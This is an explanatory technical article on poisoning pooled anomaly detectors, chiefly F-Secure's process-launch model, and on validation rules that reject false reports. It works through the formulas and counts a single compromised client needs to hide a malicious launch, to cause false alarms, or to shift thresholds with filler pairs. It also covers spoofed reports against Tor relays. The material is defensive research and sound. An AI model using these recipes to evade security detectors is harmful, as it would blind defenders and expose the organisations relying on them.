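# Input validation and range checks against poisoned reports in crowd-sourced and federated anomaly detection

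## How does pooled anomaly detection work, and where can false reports enter?

Anomaly detection software finds attacks on computers by learning what normal activity looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. It needs many examples of normal activity, so many security products pool observations from thousands of machines or from several organisations. Each machine or organisation that contributes is a *client*, and whatever it submits in one round is a *report*. A server, the *aggregator*, combines the reports into a *pooled model*, the detector or statistic that all the clients then rely on. Anyone who controls a client can send false reports to change the pooled model, which is called *poisoning*. Input validation is the simplest defence. The aggregator tests each report before adding it to the pool, and refuses or trims reports that are malformed, too large or implausible.

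### Why defenders pool reports

It is hard to tell from one machine which programs are rare. A maintenance program that runs four times a year looks unusual on any single laptop, even if every laptop in the company runs it. The security company Elastic therefore offers a detection rule, *Anomalous Process For a Windows Population* (2020), that looks for programs that are rare across a whole fleet of machines. Pooling reduces the problem but does not remove it, and Elastic still lists newly installed programs and those that run monthly or quarterly as likely causes of mistaken alerts.

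Rarity alone is also a crude signal. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020), a study from the Finnish security company F-Secure, reports that the most reliable signs of attack are common programs in an uncommon combination. Microsoft Word (winword.exe) often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt (cmd.exe), but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. When it does, the likely cause is a malicious document from a targeted phishing email. A rare program is weaker evidence, because software updates and installers often launch rare but harmless programs.

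Other detectors use the same idea. *ProblemChild* (2020) divides the frequency of a parent-child pair (one program starting another) by the frequency of the parent. It turns the result into a percentile and uses that to weight the output of a separately trained classifier.

Such comparisons need counts from many machines, which gives an attacker an opening. Almost every honest client has nothing to report about a rare pair, so a few records determine its pooled count. In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) examined 3,149 reports from F-Secure's clients and found that most pairs had each been seen by fewer than ten clients. An item that so few clients report on is a *sparse feature*. Anomaly detectors depend on sparse features because anomalies appear in them.

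### Raw counts, model updates and shared sightings

Reports come in several forms, and the form decides how much the aggregator can check.

In the simplest arrangement, which Kirichenko and colleagues call data aggregation, the clients send raw data or counts and the aggregator alone builds the model. Every entry has a plain meaning, such as "program A started program B 14 times today", so the aggregator can recognise an impossible value immediately.

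Federated learning moves the training to the clients. Busnel and Lavaur, in *Federated Learning and Network Security* (2025), describe it for intrusion detection as a cycle of five steps:

1. The server distributes an initial model.
2. Each client trains the model on network traffic that it has collected itself.
3. The clients upload their updates, which consist of the model's changed numerical weights.
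4. The server combines the updates.
5. The server distributes the new model, and the cycle begins again.

The raw traffic never leaves the client, which matters to organisations that are not allowed to share it. The clients can be thousands to billions of devices with a little data each, or a few organisations with a lot. For intrusion detection they are usually organisations, which monitor different traffic and run different security products, so honest updates can look quite different from one another. Updates are also harder to check, because a single weight means nothing by itself and negative weights are normal. The aggregator has to judge an update by its overall size or its similarity to other updates.

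Clients can also send sightings of attackers to a shared list. A typical sighting gives an internet address, a time and a description of the apparent activity from that address. The list's operator, or anyone else who acts on the sightings, may then block the address. A false sighting can therefore harm a third party who contributes nothing to the pool and may not know it exists.

Many designers of these systems seem to have given little thought to dishonest participants. García Gómez, Rieger and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Deployment Optimization for Collaborative Intrusion Detection in Layered Networks*, classified 32 publications on collaborative intrusion detection from 2002 to 2024. They rated 23 "low" on security and trust, meaning the design had minimal or no protection. The 23 included all three designs that used federated training. The selection was not meant to be exhaustive.

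### F-Secure's Process Launch Distribution model

The most detailed public experiments on checking such reports concern F-Secure's Process Launch Distribution (PLD) model, which scores how unusual it is for one program to start another. F-Secure's researchers studied it for SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI and big data. Kirichenko and colleagues attacked the model, and Marchal and colleagues tested defences later the same month.

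Each client keeps a table of the parent-child pairs it has seen, with a count of how often the parent launched the child. It sends this table to the aggregator at regular intervals. The aggregator merges the lists of pairs, adds up the counts, computes the scores and sends the pooled model back to every client. In the attack study, 247 clients reported 22,478,835 launches over 24 hours, covering 41,975 distinct pairs. F-Secure's researchers describe this method as federated learning because each client's table serves as its local model. When checking reports, it behaves like data aggregation because every number in the table is a count.

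The score compares how often program A starts program B with how often one would expect it to, given how often A starts anything and how often anything starts B. Write n(A,B) for the number of times A started B, p(A) for the number of times A started any program, c(B) for the number of times any program started B, and N for the total number of launches. Then

score(A,B) = [(n(A,B) + α₁) / (N + β₁)] ÷ ( [(p(A) + α₂) / (N + β₂)] × [(c(B) + α₃) / (N + β₃)] )

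The α and β terms are smoothing constants that prevent division by zero and limit the effect of very small counts on the score. Without them, the formula is n(A,B) × N / (p(A) × c(B)). A score of 1 then means that the pair occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, given how common its two programs are, and a score near zero means that it occurs far less often. The formula comes from pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association that normally takes the logarithm of this ratio. F-Secure's version omits the logarithm, so scores stay positive and low scores are suspicious.

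Suppose a pool contains 1,000,000 launches. Word started another program in 10,000 of them, and various programs started the command prompt in 20,000. If Word chose its child programs at random, it would have started the command prompt about 200 times (1% of 2% of a million). It did so twice, so the unsmoothed score is 2 / 200 = 0.01. Setting every α to 1 and every β to 0 raises the score to about 0.015. With the same settings, a pair of equally common programs never seen together would score about 0.005 instead of zero.

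A rare updater might run only twice in the whole pool, started by Word both times. Word would be expected to start it 0.02 times by chance, so the score is 100. The updater is as rare as the Word and command prompt pair, but it raises no suspicion, as the designers intended.

A score means little on its own, so the aggregator ranks all the launches in the pool by score and divides them into bands called *anomaly categories*. The 90% of launches with the highest scores form the least suspicious category. The next category runs from the 10th percentile down to the 1st, the third from the 1st to the 0.1th, and so on, with each threshold a tenth of the one before. If the 1st percentile in the invented pool were a score of 0.05 and the 0.1th were 0.004, the smoothed score of 0.015 would fall in the third category. The percentiles are based on launches rather than distinct pairs, so a pair with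 a thousand launches counts a thousand times as much as a pair with one.

The two F-Secure studies number these bands differently, though in both a higher number means a more suspicious launch. The attack study, by Kirichenko and colleagues, labels them 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The defence study, by Marchal and colleagues, labels them 1 to 10, with two additional categories that divide the extreme tail more finely. Patel's (2021) summary for F-Secure's blog, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, uses the newer 1-to-10 numbering. In the attack study, "category 10" covers mildly unusual launches, between the 1st and 10th percentiles, while in the defence study it covers the lowest billionth of the distribution.

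Because the aggregator adds the clients' counts, a false table can change a pair's score through any count in the formula. It can also move the thresholds through launches unrelated to the pair the attacker is targeting.

### What attackers want and what they need

In the F-Secure experiments, the attacker wants to hide an event. The attacker can take over a common program on a victim's machine and plans to use it to start another common program. This combination is rare, so the pooled model would flag it. The attacker poisons the model beforehand to move the pair into a low anomaly category, and then no machine that uses the model flags that launch. Researchers call this a backdoor attack because the detector still works normally for everything else.

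An attacker may instead want false alarms. Busnel and Lavaur point out that a manipulated detector can cause alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many warnings that they stop taking them seriously. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) describes a related case on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. Researchers found that someone had used a code-altering tool to make variants of one ransomware file. Some variants could not run but were still labeled as ransomware. A detector that learns from such files could start to flag harmless ones, although the database entry does not document any resulting false alarms.

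A third goal is to get an innocent party blocked, which does not require control of any client. In October 2024 someone sent connection attempts across the internet with sender addresses forged to look like those of relays in Tor, a volunteer-run network that protects its users' anonymity. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) and networks whose detection systems send abuse complaints, in some cases automatically. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* concludes that the purpose was apparently to get the relays onto blocklists. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a message to relay operators, gus (2024) reported that only a few relays went offline, and only temporarily. The complaints came from honest clients that had accurately recorded the traffic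 they received, so no check of the reports' format would have exposed the forgery.

How far an attacker gets depends largely on three resources.

- **Clients.** Kirichenko and colleagues gave their attacker a single one. Marchal and colleagues allowed for a few dozen, and noted that each costs something, because the attacker must either break into an existing client or buy a licence for a new one. Where joining is free, one person can run a crowd of fake participants, or *Sybil clients*.
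- **Sight of the previous pooled model.** An attacker who knows the current counts and thresholds can calculate how many false launches a pair needs. F-Secure's aggregator sends the model to every client, so one compromised machine is enough to obtain it. What the honest clients will report in the coming round remains unknown, and the attacker has to estimate it.
- **Time.** The attack can come in a single round or over many. Busnel and Lavaur mention attackers who raise the share of poisoned data little by little, so that the model drifts.

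### Kinds of check and kinds of error

Kirichenko and colleagues advise designers to list every field of a report and define each field's format, validity conditions and acceptable range. This involves two kinds of test, and failing one kind proves more than failing the other.

A *validity rule* is a test that every honest, correctly working client passes. For example, a rule can require that counts not be negative, because a program cannot start another program a negative number of times. A report that breaks the rule is false or comes from faulty software, so the aggregator can discard it without harming any client that works properly.

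A *bound* is a size limit that honest clients usually, but not always, stay within. For example, an aggregator might accept at most 1,000,000 launches per client per day. That is well above the 91,007 launches the average client reported in the attack study, but one client reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the entire pool. The researchers treated such differences as normal because a machine that compiles software can launch thousands of short-lived programs. When a report exceeds a bound, the aggregator can reject it or apply *clipping*, which reduces the oversized value to the bound and keeps the rest of the report.

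A *whole-report test* examines summary features of one report, such as the share of its launches that are rare. A table with 2,000 rows, each with a small positive count, can satisfy the validity rules and the bounds in every row and still be implausible as a whole if half of its launches belong to pairs that hardly any other client has seen. An aggregator that measures this share can reject the report.

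The term "false positive" can refer to two different errors. Bounds and whole-report tests can throw out an honest report, which is a *false rejection*, or the pooled model can flag a harmless event as suspicious, which is a *false alarm*. The same error rate can produce very different numbers of each. F-Secure's larger trial of its defence received over 40,000 reports a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 40 false rejections a day. Applied to the 22 million launches in the attack study, that rate would mean about 22,000 false alarms.

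Rejecting honest reports can also lead to false alarms. If an aggregator keeps rejecting reports from a company's few servers because servers behave unlike laptops, the pooled model learns little about what servers normally do and may flag their routine jobs. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but suggest that it can be worth accepting, because a model that has not learned rare behaviour is more likely to flag stealthy attacks. They propose explicit exceptions or a separate pooled model for clients such as servers.

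## How can one client's false counts hide an attack?

Kirichenko and colleagues tried three ways for a single client to hide a suspicious launch from every other client in the pool, and each worked on at least some of the program pairs they tested. The client submits one false table in one round, and the aggregator adds it to the honest tables without checking it. An attack succeeds if the next pooled model puts the chosen pair in a low enough anomaly category.

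The honest tables came from the study's 247 real clients, and the researchers simulated the attacker by editing one client's table. They judged an attack's stealth by comparing its number of false launches with the average client's 91,007 launches. This comparison makes attacks look a little stealthier because one very busy client raises the average, while the other 246 averaged about 68,600.

To choose each false count, the attacker has to predict what the honest clients will report in the coming round. The benefit is probably also short-lived, because the aggregator keeps building new models from updated tables. The attacker has to act while the poisoned model is in use or poison the next one as well.

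Unless otherwise noted, the categories below use the attack study's numbering, which runs from 1 (the least suspicious) through 10, 20 and so on to 90.

### Attack 1: inflate the pair's own count

The most direct way to make a rare pair look ordinary is to report it often. In the invented pool of 1,000,000 launches, Word started the command prompt twice, although chance alone would predict about 200 times. If one client adds 204 false launches of that pair to its table, the pair's score rises from 0.01 to about 1, the level expected by chance.

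The researchers give their own calculation in a longer report, Kirichenko and Marchal (2020), *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)*. The required number also follows directly from the score formula if one ignores the smoothing constants. Let J be the pair's current count, P the number of launches by the parent, C the number of launches of the child, and T the total number of launches in the pool. The score is then JT / (PC). A false launch of the pair adds one to all four counts, because it is also a launch by that parent, a launch of that child and a launch in the pool. To reach a threshold θ, the attacker needs x false launches such that

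(J + x)(T + x) / ((P + x)(C + x)) = θ

This is a quadratic equation in x. At θ = 1 the x² terms cancel, which leaves

x = (PC − JT) / (T + J − P − C)

The table below applies this to a pair that has occurred once in a pool the size of F-Secure's (22,478,835 launches). The parent and child counts and the threshold of 1 are invented.

| Launches by the parent (P) | Launches of the child (C) | Pair count expected by chance (PC/T) | False launches needed (x) |
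|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 89 | about 90 |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,224 | about 2,300 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 177,945 | about 216,000 |

For small attacks, the number of false launches needed is close to the count expected by chance multiplied by the threshold. The expected count depends on the product of the parent's count, P, and the child's count, C, so disguising a pair of very common programs takes many false launches, while fewer are needed if either program is fairly uncommon. The experiments showed the same pattern, and a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough when the parent or the child had a count in the tens of thousands.

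In the last row, the attacker needs 216,000 launches instead of 178,000 because the false launches also make the parent and the child more common, which raises the count expected by chance. The false launches would also lower the scores of other pairs with the same parent by about 9%, which might move a few harmless pairs into a more suspicious category.

The researchers tested the attack on randomly chosen rare, low-scoring pairs and published a table of ten. The attack succeeded in about half the cases with the exact calculated value and every time with a value 20% higher.

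A success rate of about half is to be expected if the calculation is right but the counts change between rounds. The exact value puts the pair's score at the old model's threshold. The pair then falls short if honest clients report slightly more launches of the parent or the child, or if the threshold rises slightly, and it gets through if the changes go the other way. Adding 20% to the false launches puts the score about 20% above the threshold in the first row of the table and about 16% above it in the last. This margin was evidently enough to absorb one day's changes, although ten pairs are too few to show that it always would be.

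The number of false launches the attacker has to inject also depends on how far the pair has to move. In one example, the researchers disguised an event in which postgres.exe, a database server, launched conhost.exe, which runs Windows text consoles. Moving the pair to category 20 took 13,683 false launches, and moving it to category 1 took 145,920. They added these to the table of a randomly chosen client that had last reported 93,423 launches. The smaller attack would increase that client's total by 15%, while the larger one would more than double it. If a company's analysts investigate only launches in category 30 and above, the attacker can stop at category 20, which takes less than a tenth as many false launches as category 1.

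Marchal and colleagues repeated the attack on a larger pool, with one poisoned table among 3,149. They tried to move five pairs from very suspicious categories into category 1. Four pairs reached it, and the fifth reached the next category up. Honest clients had reported each pair between 2 and 24 times in total. After the attack, the pooled counts ranged from 13,916 for Microsoft Teams starting Outlook to 2,684,834 for the command prompt starting cabarc.exe, an archiving tool. The attack therefore works on a larger pool, but for some pairs the attacker must report a count so large that it would stand out in almost any client's report.

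### Attack 2: subtract from the parent and child counts

The score also rises if the parent and the child become less common. An attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting their launches, but can try to offset those reports with negative counts. Kirichenko and colleagues entered negative values for both the parent and the child in the compromised client's table. In a table of pairs, a client could lower the parent's count by reporting that the parent started some other program minus 500,000 times. A negative count for the target pair itself would backfire because it would reduce J, making the pair look even rarer.

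The attack succeeded in 70% of cases when the researchers aimed for category 1 and in 80% when they aimed for category 20. It often required cutting both counts drastically, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and the right values were hard to calculate. Some attempts raised the score too little, and others pushed it below zero, which put the pair in category 90, the most suspicious category.

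Suppose again that the parent and the child each have 2,000,000 launches and that the pair has occurred once. To raise the score to 1, the attacker has to shrink both counts to about 4,300 by subtracting 1,995,700 from each. The attacker has to choose that number before the honest reports arrive, and a change of just 1% in an honest count, or 20,000 launches, is larger than the 4,300 that should remain.

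| Honest counts in the next round | Parent count after subtraction | Child count after subtraction | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 4,300 | 4,300 | 1.0 |
| Both 1% higher | 24,300 | 24,300 | 0.03 |
| Parent 1% lower, child unchanged | −15,700 | 4,300 | −0.27 |

In the last row, one factor in the denominator is negative and the other is positive, so the score is negative. The model ranks launches from the lowest score up, with the most suspicious first, so a negative score draws attention to the pair the attacker wanted to hide.

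This example is extreme. If a pair needs its score raised only a hundredfold, the attacker only has to cut the parent and child counts to about a tenth, and a 1% change in the honest counts then disrupts the attack much less. That may be why most attempts succeeded. Adding a 20% margin made the inflation attack work, but the researchers found that adjusting the calculated values for the unknown honest reports made no difference here.

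Subtraction would also distort the model far beyond the target. In the example, the scores of all other pairs with the same parent, except the one with the negative count, would rise almost four hundredfold, so other suspicious launches by that program would look ordinary too. An attacker might not mind this, but it would give the operator more chances to notice. An aggregator that rejects negative counts stops this attack completely.

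### Attack 3: add rare pairs that have nothing to do with the target

The remaining method moves the category thresholds rather than changing the target pair's count. The thresholds sit at fixed fractions of the pool's launches, ranked from lowest score to highest. A very suspicious launch ranks near the start. If the attacker inserts enough launches with even lower scores, they push the suspicious launch back past one threshold after another, although its own score has hardly changed.

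The number of launches the attacker needs follows from the definition of a percentile. Suppose L launches already score lower than the target and the attacker adds n more. The share of launches below the target is then (L + n) / (T + n), and the target clears a threshold at fraction q once this share reaches q. Solving for n gives

n = (qT − L) / (1 − q)

A target in category 50 has at most about 225 launches below it in this pool, so L hardly matters. The following table uses L = 0.

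| Category to reach | Share of launches that must score below the target | False launches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 2,500,000 |
| 10 | 1% | about 227,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% | about 22,500 |
| 30 | 0.01% | about 2,250 |

Kirichenko and colleagues give rounder figures of 2,200,000 for category 1 and 220,000 for category 10, which are 10% and 1% of the original pool. The true requirement is slightly higher because the false launches enlarge the pool. Either way, each step towards category 1 takes about ten times as many false launches as the one before, because each threshold is ten times as high.

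The attack would take far less effort if the model ranked distinct pairs instead of launches. The pool had only 41,975 distinct pairs, so about 420 extra rows with one launch each would make up 1% of the list.

The difficult part is finding enough low-scoring launches. Each false launch raises the score of its pair, as in the inflation attack, and a filler pair that rises above the target no longer helps. A filler pair's maximum count is roughly the target's score multiplied by the count that chance predicts for that filler pair. For example, two programs with 1,000,000 launches each would form a pair about 44,500 times by chance in this pool. If the target's score is 0.0005, that filler pair can take about 22 false launches. Common programs therefore make the best fillers, as long as they rarely or never start each other.

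Following this logic, the researchers took the 100 most frequent parents and the 100 most frequent children, formed all 10,000 combinations and looked up their scores in the existing model. They then selected the usable combinations and calculated the largest acceptable count for each. They write that they discarded combinations that scored lower than the target, but this is probably a slip, because the method only works if they discarded the higher-scoring ones. Finally, they cut every count by 10% as a safety margin, in case changes between rounds pushed some fillers above the target. An attacker who inflates a pair would add a margin instead.

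They tried the attack on two targets that had each occurred exactly once in the pool, and measured the lowest category they could reach.

- **fshoster32.exe, a component of F-Secure's own software, starting the Chrome browser.** They found 616 usable filler pairs and injected 9,047 launches, about 15 per pair. The target moved from category 50 to category 30.
- **OfficeClickToRun.exe, which installs and updates Microsoft Office, starting rundll32.exe, a Windows tool for running code from library files.** They found 3,258 filler pairs and injected 345,466 launches, about 106 per pair. The target moved from category 40 to category 10.

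Both results agree with the percentile calculation. The Chrome attack's 9,047 launches made up 0.04% of the enlarged pool, more than the 0.01% needed for category 30 but less than the 0.1% needed for category 20. It could have reached category 30 with about a quarter as many launches. The 345,466 launches made up 1.5%, enough for category 10 but far too few for category 1.

The attacker could use more filler with the Office target because it was less suspicious to begin with. A higher target score lets more combinations qualify as filler and lets each carry a larger count. The most suspicious launches, which an attacker would most like to hide, are therefore the hardest to move to category 1 by this method. When Marchal and colleagues ran the attack on their five pairs in the larger pool, every pair dropped by two categories and none reached category 1. For four of them, the drop was equivalent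 to moving from category 50 to 30 in the older numbering.

The attack's visibility depends on its size and on which client the attacker controls. Adding 9,047 launches increases an average client's total by about a tenth. The resulting score distribution looked the same as the original to the eye, and the small differences near zero could have come from ordinary changes in the clients' behaviour. A larger attack added 345,466 launches, which is nearly four times the average client's entire report but only 6% of what the busiest client sent. It increased the density of very low scores in the pooled model by a factor of 30. The researchers concluded that an operator who monitored changes in the thresholds between rounds would catch it.

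Patel (2020), writing about the same research on F-Secure's blog, describes the poisoned thresholds as "stacked" below the target. As a result, every launch in the Office case that scored higher than the target also ended up in category 10 or lower, including any that had been in categories 20 to 40. A single poisoned table could also hide other intruders' activity.

The same article points out that the attacker benefits from never having to include the pair they plan to use in the false table. An analyst who found the filler could tell that someone had tampered with the model, but not which launch to watch for. Inflating the pair's count instead would reveal the planned launch, because the report would list it next to an improbable number.

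### What each attack leaves in the report

An aggregator that tests reports before pooling them can examine only the submitted table, and the attacks change that table in different ways. Inflation needs a single row with a large count. The filler attack needs many rows with unremarkable counts, which averaged 15 and 106 in the experiments, compared with about 535 for the average pair in the pool. The filler attack is easier to detect from the number of rows. The randomly chosen client in the postgres.exe example normally reported 556 distinct pairs, so 616 filler pairs could more than double the length of its table, and 3,258 could make it almost seven times as long.

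| Attack | What the false table must contain | Amounts in the experiments | Must it include the target pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate the pair's count | One row with a large positive count for a pair that few or no other clients report | From a few hundred launches for cheap targets to about 2.7 million for the most expensive | Yes |
| Subtract from the parent and child counts | Negative counts that cancel most of the honest launches of both programs | Sometimes enough to shrink both counts by several orders of magnitude | No |
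| Add unrelated rare pairs | Hundreds or thousands of rows that combine common programs in rare ways, each with a modest positive count | 616 pairs with 9,047 launches, and 3,258 pairs with 345,466 launches | No |

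## Which false reports break a rule that honest reports never break?

A validity rule stops an attack only if the attacker has to submit something impossible. Many attacks don't require that, but the rules are easy to apply and stop a few attacks completely. The following table lists common rules, with examples from reports of process launches.

| Validity rule | A report that breaks it | Manipulation the rule blocks |
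|---|---|---|
| Every field has the right data type | Text in place of a count | Crashing the aggregator or making it misread the rest of the report |
| No value is missing or "not a number" | An undefined value in place of a count | Erasing a pooled count for every client |
| Counts are whole numbers of at least zero | Word started another program −500,000 times | Cancelling launches that honest clients reported |
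| Totals equal the sum of their parts | A parent total of 10, although its pairs add up to 500 | Raising a pair's count without raising the totals that partly offset it |
| Proportions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | A pair that makes up 4,000% of a client's launches | Giving one client the weight of 40 |
| Timestamps are possible | A launch dated next month | Keeping false records in the pool after they should have expired |
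| No record appears twice | The same pair in two rows, or the same report sent twice | Counting launches twice, or splitting a large count into smaller ones |

Many programming languages represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is itself NaN, so a single client could ruin a pooled count by reporting it. Comparisons such as "greater than 1,000,000" are always false for NaN, so a size limit may let it through, and the aggregator has to test for it separately. This test is also one of the few validity checks that work for model updates. The aggregator can require the right number of weights and a finite value for each, but it can't reject negative weights.

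The rule on totals makes one attack harder but doesn't stop it. If the aggregator accepted separate parent and child totals without checking them, an attacker could inflate a pair's count and leave those totals unchanged. In the earlier example of two programs with 2,000,000 launches each, the attacker would then need about 178,000 false launches instead of about 216,000. An aggregator that calculates all totals from the pair counts avoids this problem.

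Operators of ordinary data pipelines use similar rules to guard against faulty software. *Send unified telemetry submission with malformed data to the error stream*, by trink at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, proposed rejecting malformed client identifiers, invalid dates and wrong data types, and checking the range of session lengths.

### The sign rule

The pooled count for a pair is the sum of all clients' reports. If honest clients report a total of H launches for that pair and none of the attacker's numbers is negative, the pooled count is at least H. The same holds for parent counts, child counts and the total number of launches, because each is a sum of pair counts. This holds no matter how many clients the attacker controls or what the attacker knows.

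The rule therefore stops the negative-count attack completely, provided that every report passes through the check. Kirichenko and colleagues called a report with a negative count "trivial to detect and discard". Marchal and colleagues left the attack out of their tests of defences for the same reason, so there is no measured detection rate, but none is needed because a negative count always fails the check.

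If the aggregator stores counts in a fixed number of bits, a very large sum may overflow and become negative. With signed 32-bit integers, this can happen above 2,147,483,647, so an attacker could use positive reports to make the pooled count negative. The aggregator needs a larger number format or an overflow check.

An attacker can also leave out launches that really happened on a compromised machine. The rule protects the other clients' total, but not the compromised client's own contribution. If the busiest client in F-Secure's attack study had sent an empty table, the pool would have lost a quarter of its launches, though most clients have far fewer to withhold.

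### False alarms from valid counts

An attacker can lower a pair's score by raising the count expected by chance, even though no one can push the pooled count below the honest total. Reporting extra launches of a harmless pair's parent with other children raises that expected count and makes the pair look suspicious.

Using the same letters as before, let the pair have occurred J times in a pool of T launches, with P launches by the parent and C of the child. After y false launches of the parent with other children, the unsmoothed score is

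J(T + y) / ((P + y)C)

Suppose that in the invented pool of 1,000,000 launches, Word started 10,000 programs, including a document converter 100 times, and the converter ran 20,000 times in total. The pair's score is then 0.5. If one client reports 100,000 false launches of Word starting some other program, the score falls to 0.05. That was the 1st percentile in the earlier example, so the pair would now be on the edge of the third anomaly category if the thresholds stayed the same. The client only has to add one row to its false table, and that row breaks no validity rule.

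No matter how many launches the attacker adds, the score cannot fall below J/C, the share of the child's launches that came from this parent. For the rare updater that ran twice, both times started by Word, J/C is 1, so reporting more launches by Word would never make that pair look suspicious.

An attacker can get around the limit by inflating the child's count. The updater's score was 100, but about 4,000 false launches of it by other programs would reduce the score to 0.05. The next time Word started the updater, the pooled model could flag a routine update on every machine. Rare programs are the easiest targets because their counts include so few honest launches.

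The F-Secure experiments tested only attacks that hide a launch, so they give no success rate for this attack. But the score formula determines how much effort it takes, and the attacker could repeat it for many harmless programs to overwhelm analysts with alerts.

### Why honest reports sometimes fail

Validity rules can reject honest reports because real clients have bugs, run different versions and have wrong clocks. The people who write the rules can also be mistaken about what honest clients send. Without these problems, the rules should in principle cause almost no false rejections.

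Mozilla's *Incident Report* of 2025 describes a software fault that caused some Firefox reports to fail validation. Firefox sends its reports in a structured text format, and the server checks each one against a schema, a written description of the permitted fields. Engineers noticed a sudden rise in failures among reports from Firefox for Android, when about 0.9% of incoming reports were failing. A week later, up to 2% of reports from the beta version were failing. A fault in the software that assembled the finished program had replaced the text "labeled_" in a field name with "schema: ". Almost all the faulty reports came from phones with 32-bit ARM processors.

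At a failure rate of 0.9%, F-Secure's larger trial would lose about 360 reports a day. These rates come from an incident and are probably higher than normal. The concentration of failures on one type of phone is a bigger concern than the average failure rate, because the overall rejection rate can look low even if most reports from one group of clients are missing.

Version changes can have the same effect without any fault in the client. benwu reported in *Schema error for #/metrics/labeled_quantity coming from firefox desktop* that the server rejected 56,000 reports when Firefox gained a new type of measurement before the server's schema included it. In *Investigate increase in ValidationExceptions in structured-ingestion on 2021-03-28*, amiyaguchi recorded an overnight increase in validation errors from 100,000 to 396,000. Errors in the client information of one type of report accounted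 for about 300,000.

Sometimes the rule is too strict. Around 2017, 5% of reports to Mozilla failed a second schema that was more restrictive than the main one. Another schema described browser reports about synchronising data between devices. In *Get sync_ping_schema.json into mozilla-pipeline-schemas*, tcsc warned that enforcing it as written would discard most records from iOS and Android, whose software followed it less closely than the desktop version.

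Even the sign rule can fail if the aggregator applies it to a calculated value. Network routers keep running totals of the bytes they have sent, and a monitoring system subtracts one reading from the next to get the traffic in between. If a router restarts, its total returns to zero and the difference is negative. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking the data that controls large networks, therefore detects such resets and leaves out the affected intervals. The paper also describes one router bug that duplicated messages and another that changed a value's data type, so honest machines can break rules against duplicates and wrong data types too.

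For timestamps, a margin of a few minutes would allow for small clock errors, though reports from a machine set to the wrong year would still fail the check. The aggregator should also log each rejection with the client's software version and hardware. Failures that begin with a new release and affect thousands of clients suggest a bug, while a single client that suddenly sends negative counts is worth investigating.

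### Measurements that should agree

Some rules compare two measurements of the same thing. For example, the bytes one router sends over a link should equal the bytes the router at the other end receives. This resembles the rule that totals equal the sum of their parts, but the two readings come from different machines at slightly different times, so they rarely match exactly.

Hè, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems*, measured how often such rules hold. They used a language model to propose which kinds of measurements could be related, then tested all the resulting rules on recorded data. The following results are from a production network with roughly 100 routers, with a tolerance of at most 5% for each approximate equality.

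| Rule | How often it held |
|---|---|
| Traffic counts are not negative, and no router has traffic demand to itself | 100% |
| Both ends of a link report the same traffic | 96.5% |
| Traffic into a router, or into the whole network, equals traffic out | 92.3–97.5% |
| Traffic leaving the network at a router matches the separately measured demand | 73.2% |
| Traffic entering the network at a router matches the separately measured demand | 68.6% |

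Only the first row describes validity rules in the strict sense. An aggregator that rejected every report with the mismatch described in the last row would lose almost a third of its reports. Some of these mismatches are systematic. The demand figures were about 2% below the router counts, partly because some routers count packet headers, which the demand figures exclude.

CrossCheck tolerates these differences by checking agreement across the whole network. In one large network, it accepted the demand data if more than 71.4% of links agreed with the data to within about 5.6%. Krentsel and colleagues set both numbers from a period when the network was known to be working properly. Over four weeks of live data, the system raised no false alerts and detected the one known fault, a software bug that had doubled every demand figure.

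The operator's existing checks had missed that bug. Doubled figures are still positive and still add up to their totals, so nothing in the demand data alone was impossible. The router counts exposed the error because they came from a separate source.

That independence also makes such a check useful against an attacker. In F-Secure's system, every number in a client's table comes from that client, so an attacker who controls the client can make all the numbers agree. CrossCheck's tests involved faults rather than attacks, and an attacker might also falsify the second measurement.

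### Physical laws at water plants

Physical processes offer another kind of consistency check, because measurements of water levels, flows and pumps have to fit together. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, used this to protect a federated anomaly detector for water plants. Before a client's model update can enter the pool, its training data must pass a test based on two physical relationships:

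- **Tank balance.** The change in a tank's water level must match the water flowing in and out.
- **Pump and valve coupling.** A running pump or open valve must pass roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump or closed valve must pass none.

Software learned the exact rules from recordings of normal operation. For example, a tank rule predicts the level change over five seconds as a weighted sum of the metered flows plus a constant. The tolerance for each rule is 1.5 times its 99.9th-percentile error in normal data. The system rejects a batch of training data if more than 1% of its rows break at least one rule. Honest data never breaks the laws of physics, but it can exceed the tolerances and the 1% threshold, so this test is partly a validity rule and partly a bound.

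Nijsse and colleagues used data from SWaT (a small working water treatment plant built for research), WADI (a similar water distribution system), and BATADAL (a simulated city water network). They divided the normal recordings into 25 separate periods and treated each as an honest client's data. The system rejected none of these clients. The client with the most violations broke a rule in 0.51% of its rows, so a threshold of 0.5% would have rejected it.

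Zero rejections among 25 clients is encouraging, but 25 is too few to estimate the false rejection rate precisely. If the clients were independent, a false rejection rate of 11% would still produce zero rejections about one time in 20. The clients in each test also came from a single plant, so they were probably more alike than clients from separate plants would be.

The attackers wanted the detector to learn to treat recorded attacks or false data as normal. The table below shows how the test handled their training data before they tried to evade the test.

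| Manipulation | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted controls | Moved the pump and valve records out of step with the flows, by five minutes at SWaT and WADI | No batches passed at SWaT or BATADAL, and 3% passed at WADI |
| Scaled flows | Increased the flows by 30% but left the tank levels unchanged | No batches passed at SWaT or BATADAL, and 23.5% passed at WADI |
| Replayed attacks | Inserted recordings of real attacks as if they were normal operation | At SWaT, 24 of 60 batches passed with five rules and 3 of 60 with nine |
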